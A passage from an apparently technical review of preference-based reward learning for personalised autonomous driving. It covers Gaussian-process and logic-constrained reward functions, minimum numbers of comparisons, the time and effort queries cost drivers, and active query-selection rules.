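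k(a, b) = exp(−θ|a − b|²) − exp(−θ|a − o|² − θ|b − o|²)

The first term shrinks as two trajectories get farther apart in feature space. With θ = 1, it is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. So if the driver prefers a lane change at moderate speed to a very fast one, the program also raises its estimate for other lane changes at moderate speed, but leaves its estimate for a crawl almost unchanged. θ sets how quickly this influence fades with distance. The remaining term sets the score to zero at an arbitrary reference point o. A reference point is needed because adding ten to every score would change none of the driver's choices, so the choices alone can't determine the scores' overall level.

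Bıyık and colleagues also use a different choice model, called probit:

P(A preferred) = F((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 σ))

F is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a bell-shaped random number falls below a given value. In this probit model, the driver feels each trajectory's score with a random error of typical size σ and picks whichever feels higher. With σ = 1, the driver picks A 76% of the time when its score leads by 1, 92% when it leads by 2 and 99.8% when it leads by 4. The choice model used with weighted sums gives slightly lower figures. The main difference is that mistakes on easy questions are much rarer with probit.

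After the comparisons, the probability distribution over scores is not exactly bell-shaped, so the program approximates it. It finds the most probable set of scores given all the answers and fits a bell-shaped distribution around those scores. It can then use this distribution to estimate the score of any new trajectory and the uncertainty in that estimate.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this in the simple driving simulation with up to 200 queries. When the simulated driver's true reward function contained squares and products of the features, the Gaussian process learned it better than a weighted sum did. The weighted sum's results varied widely depending on how close the true function was to linear. When the true function was a weighted sum, the linear method learned faster, and the Gaussian process needed more queries to match it.

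A Gaussian process needs more queries as the number of features grows. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) added a simulated swimming robot with ten features. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still did worse than the linear method after 200 queries. This is because it learns about a trajectory mainly from similar ones, and in ten dimensions most trajectories have few close neighbours. If each feature had only three levels, four features would give 81 combinations and ten would give 59,049.

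The human study used a robot arm playing a form of mini-golf, not a car. Ten people privately scored eight targets from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. After 15 queries, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of test answers and the linear model predicted 62%. People then rated the robot's best shot at 6.9 out of 9 with the Gaussian process and 3.4 with the linear model.

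The task was nearly ideal for the Gaussian process. A weighted sum of speed and angle always rises in one direction, so its highest-scoring shot is at the edge of the robot's range, never at a target in the middle. A weighted sum of the usual driving features is less restrictive, because features such as (v − 1)² allow the best speed to be in the middle of the range. The accuracy figures also come from only five test questions per person. Still, 15 answers were enough to learn something useful about a curved reward function with two features, which is encouraging for a car that needs to learn only, say, a following distance and a braking strength.

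The 2023 work also includes a version that looks only for the best trajectory, without trying to score the others accurately. One of the two trajectories in every query is the one the program currently rates highest, so the person never has to choose between two that the program already rates as bad. In simulation, this version came closest to the best trajectory when there were few queries. It is related to preferential Bayesian optimisation, which uses comparisons to search for the best controller settings.

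### Several reward functions and a way of switching

The reward functions described so far stay the same from one query to the next. The parent who hurried to work and drove gently home with a sleeping child would need two of them. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, by Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, gives each driver a separate weighted sum for each mood and a rule for how moods change. In their example, a driver politely slows down when another car cuts in, gets annoyed, and blocks the next car that tries it.

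With two moods, the model is

R₁(ξ) = w₁·Φ(ξ) and R₂(ξ) = w₂·Φ(ξ)

P(mood 1 next) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·Φ(ξ_prev)))

where ξ_prev is the trajectory the driver has just experienced. The weights in α describe how the experience affects the driver's mood. Suppose that after being cut off, the driver is rushed with a probability of 70% and calm with a probability of 30%. A rushed driver would pick the faster of two trajectories 90% of the time, and a calm one 20% of the time. The program then expects the faster choice 69% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). If the driver does pick it, the probability of a rushed mood rises to 91%.

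Separate comparisons reveal little about such switches, so each query is a sequence in three parts. The person watches an opening scene, meant to set the mood, and then chooses between two continuations. The chosen continuation leads into another scene and another choice. Basu and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that ordinary pairwise comparisons can identify only a single reward function. They hoped that linking the comparisons would overcome this limit, and in simulation they recovered both sets of weights, though they had no proof that this is always possible.

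Learning a driver's moods took many questions. With five driving features, the program has 15 weights to learn, five for each of the two moods and five for switching between them, while a single weighted sum has only five. The researchers ran the simulations for 600 queries with simulated drivers who never made mistakes and for 2,000 queries with drivers who did, and each query contains two choices. The program learned the switching weights slowest. It also learned a mood faster when the driver was in it more often, so a rare but important mood, such as panic, would be among the last it learned.

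The study with ten real people found little sign of separate moods. The researchers first learned a general model from 50 of the linked queries, then adapted it to each person. For each person, the two learned reward functions differed by only 6 to 12% in the average reward they gave. People rated the trajectories from their learned weights above those from randomly altered weights, but their ratings didn't depend significantly on the mood that the opening scene was supposed to create.

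Basu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that legal driving is a small part of what the reward functions can describe, so most of the questions went into finding that part and few were left for telling moods apart. The second is that a simple simulation may not make anybody angry. The ten people may also not have changed their preferences much, or starting everyone from the same general model may have kept the learned reward functions for the two moods similar. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It is still plausible that people's wishes change with circumstances, but this model needs far more answers than a driver would give and has not yet shown a clear switch in a real person.

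### Rules that no preference can override

Some drivers prefer a rolling stop at stop signs, where the car slows to walking pace without fully stopping. This is illegal, but a program that learns only from preferences would learn to do it. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) therefore build the reward function from the traffic rules, so that the driver's preferences affect only the choice between lawful trajectories.

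They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its main operators are "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "and" (∧). The stop-sign rule has the form

◇□(position condition ∧ v = 0) ∧ □(v ≥ 0)

In words, the car eventually reaches a permitted position at the sign and stays there at zero speed, and it never rolls backwards.

The logic also provides a number, called robustness, for how far a trajectory is from the boundary between keeping a rule and breaking it. If the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian, a car that stays 5 metres away has a robustness of 3, and one whose closest distance is 1.5 metres has a robustness of −0.5. For "always", the program takes the lowest value over the trajectory, and for "eventually" the highest. For two rules joined by "and", it takes the lower of their two values. The result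 is positive for a trajectory that keeps all the rules and negative for one that breaks any of them.

Weighted signal temporal logic multiplies these numbers by positive weights before comparing them. For two rules with robustness r₁ and r₂, the score is

min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂)

Take three trajectories past a pedestrian, with one rule on distance and one on speed:

| Trajectory | Margin on distance | Margin on speed | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score with weights (0.3, 1) |
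|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| C (speeding) | 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Changing the weights can reverse the order of A and B, so the weights can represent a driver's taste. But C stays below zero whatever the weights are, because a negative number times a positive one is negative. The safety guarantee consists only of this fact, and it holds even if the driver prefers C in every query. No weights fit those answers, so the program finds weights that fit as many of the other answers as possible.

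The stop sign rule needs an adjustment because a car at a complete standstill satisfies v = 0 with a margin of exactly zero, so every lawful stop would tie. Karagulle and colleagues replace the condition with a yes-or-no signal worth plus infinity when the car meets it and minus infinity when it doesn't. The rest of the rule then ranks the trajectories that include a full stop, while a rolling stop scores minus infinity regardless of how smooth it feels.

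Eight people each compared 50 pairs of lawful trajectories at a stop sign, and eight compared 50 pairs at a pedestrian crossing. After training on 35 of the pairs, the method predicted the other 15 with an average accuracy of 77.0% at the stop sign and 91.4% at the crossing. Two ordinary methods reached about 76% and 88%, so building in the rules did not reduce accuracy.

The researchers then paired lawful stops with unlawful ones and, using one participant's answers, checked how often each method ranked the lawful trajectory higher. The ordinary methods did so in only 40% and 31% of the pairs, worse than chance, because they had been trained only on lawful trajectories and so hadn't learned that breaking the rule was bad. Adding 50 pairs of lawful and unlawful trajectories to the training raised these figures to 87% and 100%. So an ordinary method can learn to avoid the violations in its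 training data, but even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that it will avoid a new kind. The logical method was guaranteed to score 100%, and it did so without training on any violations.

### Asking no more than twelve questions

Karagulle and colleagues admitted that even fifty pairs could overwhelm people. In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues combined the weighted rules with a probability distribution over possible weights and active query selection. The program draws a fixed sample of possible weight sets, gives them equal probability and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer. It stops when one set reaches 99% probability or after 12 answers. With simulated drivers who made no mistakes, it needed a median of 10 questions, compared with about 25 when it chose questions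 at random.

Eleven people then sat in a driving simulator and compared recordings of an approach to a pedestrian crossing and of overtaking. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 lawful trajectories for each scenario. The learned weights matched 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the answers to three further questions per person and scenario. The program reached its 99% threshold in all but four of the 21 cases, and where it did, the weights matched 86% of the further answers. In three of the other four cases, the weights matched at most one of the three further answers.

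These are good results for so few questions, but the task was small. Seventeen trajectories make only 136 possible pairs, and each further question compared the program's top choice with another trajectory. One compared it with the trajectory the program ranked last, which would be an easy choice for a person who broadly agreed with the program. The 99% also measures confidence only relative to the sampled weight sets, so it can be high even when none of them describes the driver well.

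The rules also limit what the method can express. In the overtaking scenario, the margin on each condition grows with either distance from the other car or speed relative to it. If one trajectory has larger margins than another at every moment, every set of weights gives it at least as high a score. The method therefore can't represent a driver who finds such a wide, fast manoeuvre excessive and would rather pass a little closer and more slowly.

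The formula can also rank similar-looking trajectories very differently. For one participant, the learned weights ranked two approaches to the crossing second and eleventh out of 17, although the car kept much the same distance from the pedestrian in both. A Gaussian process that used only that distance would have scored them almost alike. Karagulle and colleagues see this as evidence that logic captures subtler characteristics, but the program never asked anyone to compare those two trajectories, so the gap could equally be an accident of the formula. The formula is, however, meant to separate trajectories sharply when one follows a rule and the other breaks it. When the researchers added a little random noise to another participant's fourth-ranked trajectory, it broke a rule and dropped to last place.

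The guarantee covers only rules written into the formula, and only as far as the car measures speeds and distances correctly. It also assumes that a lawful trajectory is available. If a fallen tree leaves no way forward except across a solid line, every option scores below zero, and the driver's weights help decide which rule the car breaks. In both studies, the program ranked finished recordings. The researchers have not yet connected the learned formula to a controller that drives the car, though other work has shown how to build controllers from formulas of this kind.

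### Choosing between the four

| Reward function | What it adds to a weighted sum | Answers from people | How readable it is | Protection against unsafe preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned feature | Almost any pattern in the network's inputs | 100 per driver | Hand-coded weights are readable; the network needs plots | None built in |
| Gaussian process | Any smooth function of a few features | 15 per person, for a golfing robot with two features | Plots, which get harder with more features | None built in |
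| Switching moods | Preferences that change with events | 50 linked queries for a general model, then more per person | Weights for each mood, but the moods have no names | None built in |
| Weighted rules | Different priorities among the rules | 50 pairs, or at most 12 with active selection | Rules are readable; weights are not | No rule-breaking trajectory can outrank a lawful one |

The numbers of answers used in these studies can't rank the methods, because the tasks differ so much. Choosing among 17 recordings is easier than scoring every trajectory a car might drive. Bıyık and colleagues wrote in 2023 that neural networks without hand-coded features usually need tens of thousands of queries. Results from PreferenceEKF suggest that far fewer could be enough, but so far only with simulated answers. No study here shows a more flexible reward function learning a real driver's preferences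 from fewer answers than a weighted sum would need for the same task.

Anyone can check the rules in a temporal-logic formula, but its weights can mislead. When two rules joined by "and" have equal margins, the one with the smaller weight determines the score. A driver who saw a weight of 0.3 on distance and 1 on speed might well conclude that speed mattered more, when in this case distance would determine the score. In a formula that says "not both", the rule with the larger weight determines it.

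Safety is the clearest difference, but a car can get it with the other reward functions too. A planner could discard every trajectory that breaks a rule, then use a neural network or a Gaussian process to score the rest. This would give the same protection against a driver's preference for rolling stops, as long as a lawful trajectory remained. The car could then ask mainly about lawful driving, where Basu and colleagues had too few questions.

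## How many comparisons are needed and what they cost the driver

A car needs enough answers to distinguish one driver's weights from another's, whatever algorithm it uses. This minimum is easy to calculate and is a useful check on the published numbers, which range from about ten to 200 comparisons for tasks that look similar.

### The smallest possible number of answers

An answer to "A or B?" carries at most one bit of information. There are only 2ⁿ possible sequences of n answers, so a program that uses nothing else can reach at most 2ⁿ different estimates of the weights. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* that a strict choice gives no information about how much better the chosen trajectory was.

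It needs enough estimates for one of them to suit every driver. Suppose an alignment score of 0.95 is good enough, which means that the learned and true weights point within about 18 degrees of each other. With three features, the possible directions form the surface of a globe. The directions within 18 degrees of the true one form a cap, like the area around a pole, and the cap covers (1 − 0.95)/2 of the surface, or one part in 40. With four features the surface gains a dimension, and the cap's share shrinks to

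(θ − sin θ cos θ) / π = 0.0067, with θ = arccos 0.95 = 0.318 radians

or about 1/150. A single estimate is therefore good enough for only one in 150 of all possible drivers. Seven answers allow 128 estimates, which can suit at most 85% of drivers, and eight answers allow 256. In bits, the requirement is log₂ 150, or 7.2. With seven features the share is about 1/6,600 and the requirement is 12.7 bits, so the program needs about 13 answers.

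Drivers also make mistakes, and the program can't tell which answers are the mistakes. If each answer has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, it carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. If one answer in five is wrong, that comes to 0.28 bits, and the minimum rises to about 26 answers with four features and 46 with seven.

| Features | Share of directions within 0.95 of the truth | Bits required, or perfect answers | Answers if one in ten is wrong | Answers if one in five is wrong |
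|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/150 | 7.2 | 14 | 26 |
| 5 | 1/540 | 9.1 | 17 | 33 |
| 7 | 1/6,600 | 12.7 | 24 | 46 |
| 10 | 1/260,000 | 18.0 | 34 | 65 |

The error rate of one in five is an assumption, but researchers could check it by asking the same questions twice. A driver who errs on one answer in five would repeat an earlier answer only 68% of the time. Karagulle and colleagues asked people their stop-sign questions twice to see how decisive they were, and every method they tried made worse predictions for the less consistent people.

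No choice of questions can get below this minimum, and a real program will usually need considerably more comparisons. To reach the minimum, the program would have to find a pair of drivable trajectories that splits the remaining possibilities in half for every question. Late in the questioning, such pairs tend to be close calls, on which people make more mistakes.

Knowing something about drivers' preferences before the first question can greatly lower the minimum, which was calculated as if every direction were equally likely. For example, hardly anyone wants to hit other cars or drive across the lane markings. If the program already knows the sign of each of the four weights, only a sixteenth of the directions remain possible. This saves four bits, and with one wrong answer in five, the minimum falls from 26 questions to about 12. With seven features and seven known signs, it falls from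 46 to about 20.

The number of answers needed also depends on the required accuracy. With four features, an alignment of 0.99 requires 10.7 bits, or about 38 answers if one in five is wrong. If the designer accepts an alignment of 0.95 for nine out of ten drivers, about 22 answers are enough in principle. A study can succeed with only ten or twelve answers, but only if it started with some prior knowledge, estimated something easier than the weights, or had unusually consistent participants.

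### What researchers have asked for

Most published counts are budgets. Researchers decided in advance to ask 50, 100 or 150 questions, then looked at what the program had learned. Only a few methods had a rule for when to stop asking. The table includes one result from preferential Bayesian optimisation, which searches for controller settings by comparison. That result comes from *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025), which used the method to tune a planner for a simulated passenger.

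| Study | What the program learned | Who answered | Comparisons | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh, simulation | 5 weights | A simulated driver who made no mistakes | 200 | Closeness to the true weights |
| Sadigh, user study | Weights, from a preset starting belief | People | 10 | Ratings against altered weights |
| Bıyık and Sadigh, driving | 4 weights | 10 people | 150, of which 70 were enough | Safe and sensible steering |
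| Bıyık and Sadigh, ball tossing | 4 weights | 10 people | 150, of which 100 were enough | "Reasonable convergence" |
| Katz and colleagues | 4 weights and a learned feature | 15 people | 100 | Predicting new answers |
| Karagulle and colleagues | Weights in a traffic-rule formula | 8 people per scenario | 50 | Predicting held-back answers |
| Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues | Weights in a traffic-rule formula | 11 people | At most 12 | 99% belief in one set of weights, then predicting new answers |
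| *Online Personalized Preference Learning Method Based on In-Formative Query* | Weights on 9 measurements, grouped under safety, comfort and efficiency | 29 people | 11.1 on average | A stopping rule, then ratings |
| Theiner and colleagues | 5 planner weights | A simulated passenger | About 60 | Low regret |

The 200 comparisons in Sadigh's simulation are more than twenty times the minimum for five features and perfect answers. Some of the gap comes from the belief update, which treats the simulated driver's answers as unreliable even though they are always correct. The simulation also used a fixed number of comparisons, so although the belief had gathered near the true weights after 200, this doesn't show that all 200 were needed.

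### Ten questions in 2017

Sadigh's user study tested only whether a person could work with the algorithm and end up with a reasonable reward function. The researchers started the program with a reference belief about the weights, and each person then answered ten queries to personalise it.

Nobody knew these people's true weights, so the researchers asked for ratings. They took the average of each person's final belief and had the simulated car drive by those weights, as well as by two altered versions, one changed a lot and one changed slightly. People rated the trajectories on a seven-point scale. The large change was a basic check, since a method that can't beat very different weights has learned nothing useful. The slight change was a harder test of whether the learned weights were better than similar ones.

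People preferred the driving based on the learned weights. But most of them had very similar weights, and Sadigh accepts that the study doesn't yet show that people can use the method to personalise a car. In the dissertation, Sadigh attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator, which may have been too crude to reveal differences between people.

The preset belief is another possible explanation. With one answer in five wrong, ten answers carry at most 2.8 bits, while finding five weights from scratch takes 9.1 bits, so most of the information in the program's final estimate could have come from the preset belief. To separate the effect of the answers from that of the preset belief, the researchers could have added a car that drove by the preset belief without asking any questions, or by another participant's weights. Their altered weights can't separate the two effects, because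 a good set of average weights would also beat a distorted copy of itself.

### A hundred and fifty questions in 2018

Bıyık and Sadigh gave ten people a much longer session of 150 queries. The program chose the queries in batches of ten, using all the answers so far, but it couldn't adjust to a new answer until the current batch was finished.

The driving results resembled those of 2017. The learned weights were very similar across people, except for the two who judged collisions in unexpected ways. Bıyık and Sadigh attributed this to the task, which mainly captures natural driving behaviour. They then fixed the car's speed, so that the planner chose only the steering, and watched how the car drove with weights learned from different numbers of queries. They judged 70 queries to be enough for safe and sensible driving.

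That result is weaker than the number makes it seem. The researchers judged the driving themselves, from one scenario, and report no ratings by the ten people and no test on new pairs. The test also fixed the speed, which is one of the things drivers most obviously disagree about. Nearly everyone wants sensible driving, and the ten people's weights were similar, so a car with one set of average weights would probably have driven sensibly without asking any questions. The 70 queries therefore measure how long it takes to teach a program ordinary driving from a blank start, rather than how long it takes to learn how one driver differs from another.

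The same people also compared throws by a simulated robot that tossed a ball towards a red basket and a green basket. The four features were the throw's distance and height, the number of flips and the distance to the nearest basket. Here their preferences differed. Three wanted the red basket. Others wanted the green one, and some of those preferred a throw that flew far past it to one that landed in the red, because the long throw was at least aimed at the right target. Another group had similar tastes but far less certain weights, because its members weren't sure how to judge a ball that dropped between the baskets. Bıyık and Sadigh took the learned weights of one person who preferred green and one who preferred red, and had the robot throw accordingly. They noted that 100 queries were enough for reasonable convergence.

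### Where "about 100" comes from

*Online Personalized Preference Learning Method Based on In-Formative Query* later presented this ball-tossing figure as a fact about drivers and gave it as a reason for developing a faster method. Its introduction states that even with batch learning, a program needs about 100 queries to obtain a driver's preference, and calls this unacceptable for drivers. It cites Bıyık and Sadigh's paper as the source. The discussion cites the same paper for the broader claim that research on people and robots often requires as many as 100 queries.

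For driving, Bıyık and Sadigh asked 150 queries and judged 70 sufficient. Misreporting this as "about 100" does little harm to the argument, because a driver who won't answer 100 questions probably won't answer 70 either. But "about 100" sounds like a measured requirement for learning what a driver wants, and the 2018 study didn't measure one.

Other figures of 100 in this literature are design choices. Katz and colleagues aimed to collect 100 answers from each driver. Sadigh used 100 comparisons to estimate how far an already learned reward function might be from a person's real one, so these would be in addition to the questions used for learning.

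### Four finishing lines

The counts would be hard to compare even if every researcher had used the same car and features, because the programs were designed to reach different goals.

Most simulations test how well a method recovers the driver's weights, usually by measuring alignment, but alignment can be a poor guide to how the car will drive. In the earlier example, a car can merge in front of another car, with a speed of 1.0 and a closeness of 0.8, or behind it, with a speed of 0.7 and a closeness of 0.2. A driver with a weight of 1 on speed prefers to merge behind whenever the weight on closeness is below −0.5. Closeness weights of −0.6 and −3 therefore lead to the same manoeuvre although their alignment is only 0.76, while −0.49 and −0.51 lead to opposite manoeuvres despite an alignment of 0.9999.

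Researchers can test a program's predictions of new choices with real people, but the result depends on the people as well as the program. If the test pairs differ evenly in every direction, weights with an alignment of 0.95 pick the wrong trajectory in one pair out of ten. If the driver also gets one answer in five wrong, the program's predictions match 74% of the answers, and even the driver's exact weights would match only 80%. The 77% accuracy that Karagulle and colleagues reached at the stop sign could therefore be excellent or mediocre. Closer pairs would also have been harder to predict, but the researchers had chosen pairs that differed by more than a threshold, set by eye at the point where people began to have trouble seeing a difference.

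Regret measures how much the remaining error matters to the driver. It is the score of the best possible trajectory minus the score of the one the program found. In the merging example, for a driver whose true weight on closeness is −0.51, merging behind scores 0.598 and merging in front scores 0.592. Choosing the wrong manoeuvre lowers the score by only 0.006. A program that aims for low regret can ignore such close calls and use its questions elsewhere.

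Theiner and colleagues used regret as their standard. Their planner had five weights, penalising acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, and abrupt changes in acceleration along and across the road. They built the simulated passenger from recordings of one human driving style, and it preferred whichever lap looked more like that style. In the run they describe in detail, the ordinary search took about 60 comparisons to match the regret that a version primed with recordings of other driving styles had at its first comparison. After about 70 comparisons, the ordinary search settled on worse weights than the primed one. The researchers couldn't have plotted regret for a real passenger, because it is calculated from scores that comparisons don't reveal.

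Carmakers ultimately want satisfied drivers, and ratings or a test ride can show whether the method has satisfied them. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), people judged the driving that resulted from two ways of asking questions, and preferred the car that had learned from the richer questions to the one that had learned from comparisons only. Schwager and colleagues complain that research on personalised driving functions usually skips this step and checks only how closely the model reproduces a person's recorded driving.

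Satisfying a driver can take far fewer answers than recovering the weights. If the car only has to find the driver's favourite among 30 prepared trajectories, it needs log₂ 30, or about 4.9, bits of information. That takes at least five answers if all are correct, or about 18 if one in five is wrong. If any of the driver's top three would do, the car needs 3.3 bits, or about 12 answers at the same error rate. These minimums apply only if the program has features that relate the trajectories to each other. Without them, even a driver who never errs has to make 29 comparisons, because every trajectory except the favourite has to lose at least once.

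### What one comparison asks of a person

For each comparison, the driver has to sit through two manoeuvres, remember the first and choose between them. Clips on a screen can follow each other directly, but in a car the second manoeuvre can't happen until the same situation comes up again on the road.

Some programs save time by asking the driver to compare each new manoeuvre with their favourite so far, without riding through the favourite again. *Online Personalized Preference Learning Method Based on In-Formative Query* used this method with 29 people, so every query after the first pair took one new ride instead of two. However, the method relies more on the driver's memory. If the favourite was the third ride, a driver comparing it with the twelfth has had eight other rides in between. The participants answered four questions about each pair, on safety, comfort, efficiency and overall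 preference, so an average of 11.1 comparisons meant about 44 answers.

Mo and colleagues designed their method so that passengers wouldn't have to recall and compare complete trips. The program compares the average emotion scores of two trips and treats the higher-scoring one as the trip the passenger prefers. This works only if a car can measure how content a passenger is. In their simulations, the emotion score came from the simulated passenger's profile, so they didn't have to measure it.

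The driver also has to wait for each question when the program works them out separately. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that participants in an earlier robot study raised concerns about how slow the method was.

A tired driver makes more mistakes, so the program needs more answers, which tires the driver further. With four features, the minimum is 14 answers if one in ten is wrong, 26 if one in five is wrong and 88 if one in three is wrong. One of the 29 people in the lane-centring study gave contradictory answers to some pairs and needed 27 comparisons, compared with an average of about 11. The researchers describe contradictions as common but don't establish whether tiredness caused them, and some may have come from hard questions. Bıyık and colleagues warn that a program which chooses questions only to reduce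 its own uncertainty can produce some that are very difficult to answer, which lead to wrong answers and indecision.

### Bad rides along the way

To find out what a driver likes, a program has to try things the driver may not like. This takes a few seconds on a screen, but in a moving car the driver also feels every bad guess.

The ordinary search in Theiner and colleagues' simulation tried laps with excessive speeds and others that were needlessly slow through corners. It also combined hard braking or accelerating with hard cornering, which human drivers usually avoid. The planner's limits kept the car on the road and within its tires' grip, but they did not rule out these laps. A real passenger would have had to sit through them and would have learned little from them.

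Some informative questions are too dangerous to ask on a real road. Sadigh counts it as an advantage of active query selection that it can include moral dilemmas, which almost never appear in recorded driving and make the driver choose between two bad outcomes. Bıyık and Sadigh call for further research before anyone uses their algorithms on safety-critical machines, to make sure that the search doesn't try unsafe actions. A car that asks its questions on the road has to leave out the dangerous ones and make up for them with a larger number of safer questions, with simulation or with rules.

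Motion sickness is another burden on the driver, and it made people leave Haselberger and colleagues' moving simulator. It also distorts the answers, because those who feel slightly ill but carry on may start to prefer gentle driving, whatever they liked at the beginning. The program will treat this change as a correction of their earlier answers.

### A new situation, a new set of questions

A learned reward function may not carry over well to situations the driver was never asked about, although much of its appeal is that in principle it should. Sadigh and colleagues note that the function depends strongly on the environments and trajectories that came up during training. If a driver has compared only ways of taking bends, for example, the program has no direct evidence about how much of a gap to leave behind a lorry.

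Researchers have mostly dealt with this by asking a new set of questions for each situation. Karagulle and colleagues used one set of 50 pairs for the stop sign and another for the pedestrian crossing. The lane-centring method covers a single-lane bend with no other traffic, and its developers expect other functions to need their own preference models. If a car needed eleven comparisons for each of five situations (bends, lane changes, merging, following and junctions), the total would be 55. Answers about one situation would probably help with the next, so this is closer to an upper estimate.

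### Minutes on a screen, hours on a road

The studies report the number of queries but seldom how long they took, so the time has to be estimated. If a driver watches two five-second clips on a screen, takes five seconds to choose and waits five seconds while the computer prepares the next pair, each query takes 20 seconds. Bıyık and Sadigh's batch methods needed about five seconds of computing per query for driving, compared with 79 seconds when each query was chosen separately.

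Suppose a moving car takes 15 seconds to complete the manoeuvre and another 45 seconds to reach the next suitable bend on a test loop, so that each ride takes a minute. The lane-centring study used such a loop in its simulator, with long straights where the car slowed to 15 km/h to give people time to judge. At that speed, the car covers just under 190 metres in 45 seconds. On ordinary roads, suppose a comparable situation, such as a slow car ahead and a free lane beside it, comes up every five minutes.

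| Setting | Time per comparison | 10 comparisons | 70 comparisons | 150 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips on a screen | 20 seconds | 3 minutes | 23 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Test loop, one new ride against the favourite so far | 1 minute, plus 1 for the first ride | 11 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes | 2 hours 31 minutes |
| Test loop, two new rides each time | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes | 5 hours |
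| Ordinary road, two new rides each time | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 11 hours 40 minutes | 25 hours |

These times don't include breaks, repeated rides or follow-up questions. The last row also assumes, optimistically, that the two situations are comparable. On a real road, the second lane change may happen in heavier traffic or in the rain, and the driver will then be judging the circumstances as well as the car.

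Longer test drives take even more of the driver's time. Each comparison in Theiner and colleagues' simulation took two laps of a 2.4-kilometre track. Sixty comparisons would take 288 kilometres, or almost five hours at an average of 60 km/h. They say that tuning more than three parameters by preference took an impractical number of test drives in their scenario.

A carmaker could save most of this time by asking the questions on a screen, using clips of each manoeuvre, perhaps while the car is charging. But clips leave out the feeling of braking and cornering, which is much of what drivers care about, so the answers may reflect how a manoeuvre looks rather than how it feels.

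### How many questions drivers accept

Nobody seems to have measured how burdensome the comparisons are for drivers. The lane-centring paper calls about 100 queries unacceptable for drivers, but the reference it cites supports only the number, and the 29 people in its experiment were never asked how many they would put up with. Karagulle and colleagues' remark that even fifty pairs could be overwhelming is at least based on watching people compare them, though they report no ratings of effort and no count of people who wanted to stop. Theiner and colleagues' remark about impractical numbers comes from a study without any human passengers.

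Volunteers can answer more than fifty queries. In Bıyık and Sadigh's study, ten people each answered 150, and in Katz and colleagues' study, fifteen drivers each answered 175, including the test questions. At 20 seconds per query, 175 queries take just under an hour. These figures show only what is possible, because study volunteers will do many things that the owner of a new car won't.

The direct way to find out would be to let drivers stop whenever they liked and record when they did. *Online Personalized Preference Learning Method Based on In-Formative Query* describes a product that would work this way, with the car learning only as long as the driver keeps asking for another comparison. The drivers' satisfaction would also have to be recorded, since some would stop because they liked the car and others because they had given up. The answer would also depend heavily on the setting. Drivers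 might accept twenty-three minutes in front of a screen, once, when the car is new, but probably not the same 70 questions spread over nearly twelve hours of driving.

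## Choosing the question that teaches most

If a driver will answer only a few questions, the program shouldn't use them on pairs whose answers it can already predict. Once the driver's answers make it fairly clear that they dislike harsh braking, another pair that differs only in braking will teach the program very little. Active query selection scores each candidate pair by how much its answer should teach the program, which then asks about the highest-scoring pair. The methods differ mainly in what this score measures.

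Ideally, the program would plan the whole series of questions, with a different follow-up for every possible answer. That takes far too much computation, so nearly all published methods use greedy selection, which means they choose the best next question without considering the ones that will come after it.

### Volume removal

In the 2017 method by Sadigh and colleagues, the score measures how much of the belief an answer will remove. When the program updates its belief, the old probabilities multiplied by the chances of the answer add up to less than one. The shortfall, before the program rescales them, is the volume removed. Bıyık and Sadigh write the score of a query as

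min{ E[1 − P(A preferred, given w)], E[1 − P(B preferred, given w)] }

where E is the average over the belief. One expression gives the volume removed if the driver picks A, the other the volume removed if the driver picks B. The program doesn't know which answer it will get, so it counts only the smaller volume and looks for the query where that is largest. The two volumes always add up to 1, so no query can score more than 0.5, and a query reaches 0.5 when both answers are equally likely under the current belief.

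Sadigh and colleagues proved that greedy selection by this rule removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. With ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so 30 greedy questions would remove at least 95% as much volume as the best strategy would with 10. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question never removes more volume later than it would have removed earlier.

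However, a query can remove volume without the program learning anything. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query with two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. Every driver would pick each trajectory half the time, so every weight vector loses half its probability. This removes a volume of 0.5 but leaves the proportions between the vectors unchanged. Twenty such queries would remove all but about a millionth of the volume, which would satisfy the guarantee.

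The method still worked well in experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to a weak search, which tends to stop at a pair that merely scores better than similar pairs. It would also help if the program scored pairs with the cruder choice rule that Sadigh used to speed up the random walk, because under that rule a pair of identical options removes no volume.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed scoring a query by its information gain instead. They show that the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights equals

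H(answer) − E[H(answer, given w)]

where H is uncertainty in bits. H(answer) is how unsure the program is about what the driver will say. The term after the minus sign is how unsure the driver would be, averaged over all the drivers who are still possible. A good question is therefore one that the program can't predict and the driver can answer without hesitation.

The example with the brisk, balanced and gentle drivers shows the difference between the two rules. Each row gives A's lead over B in speed and comfort:

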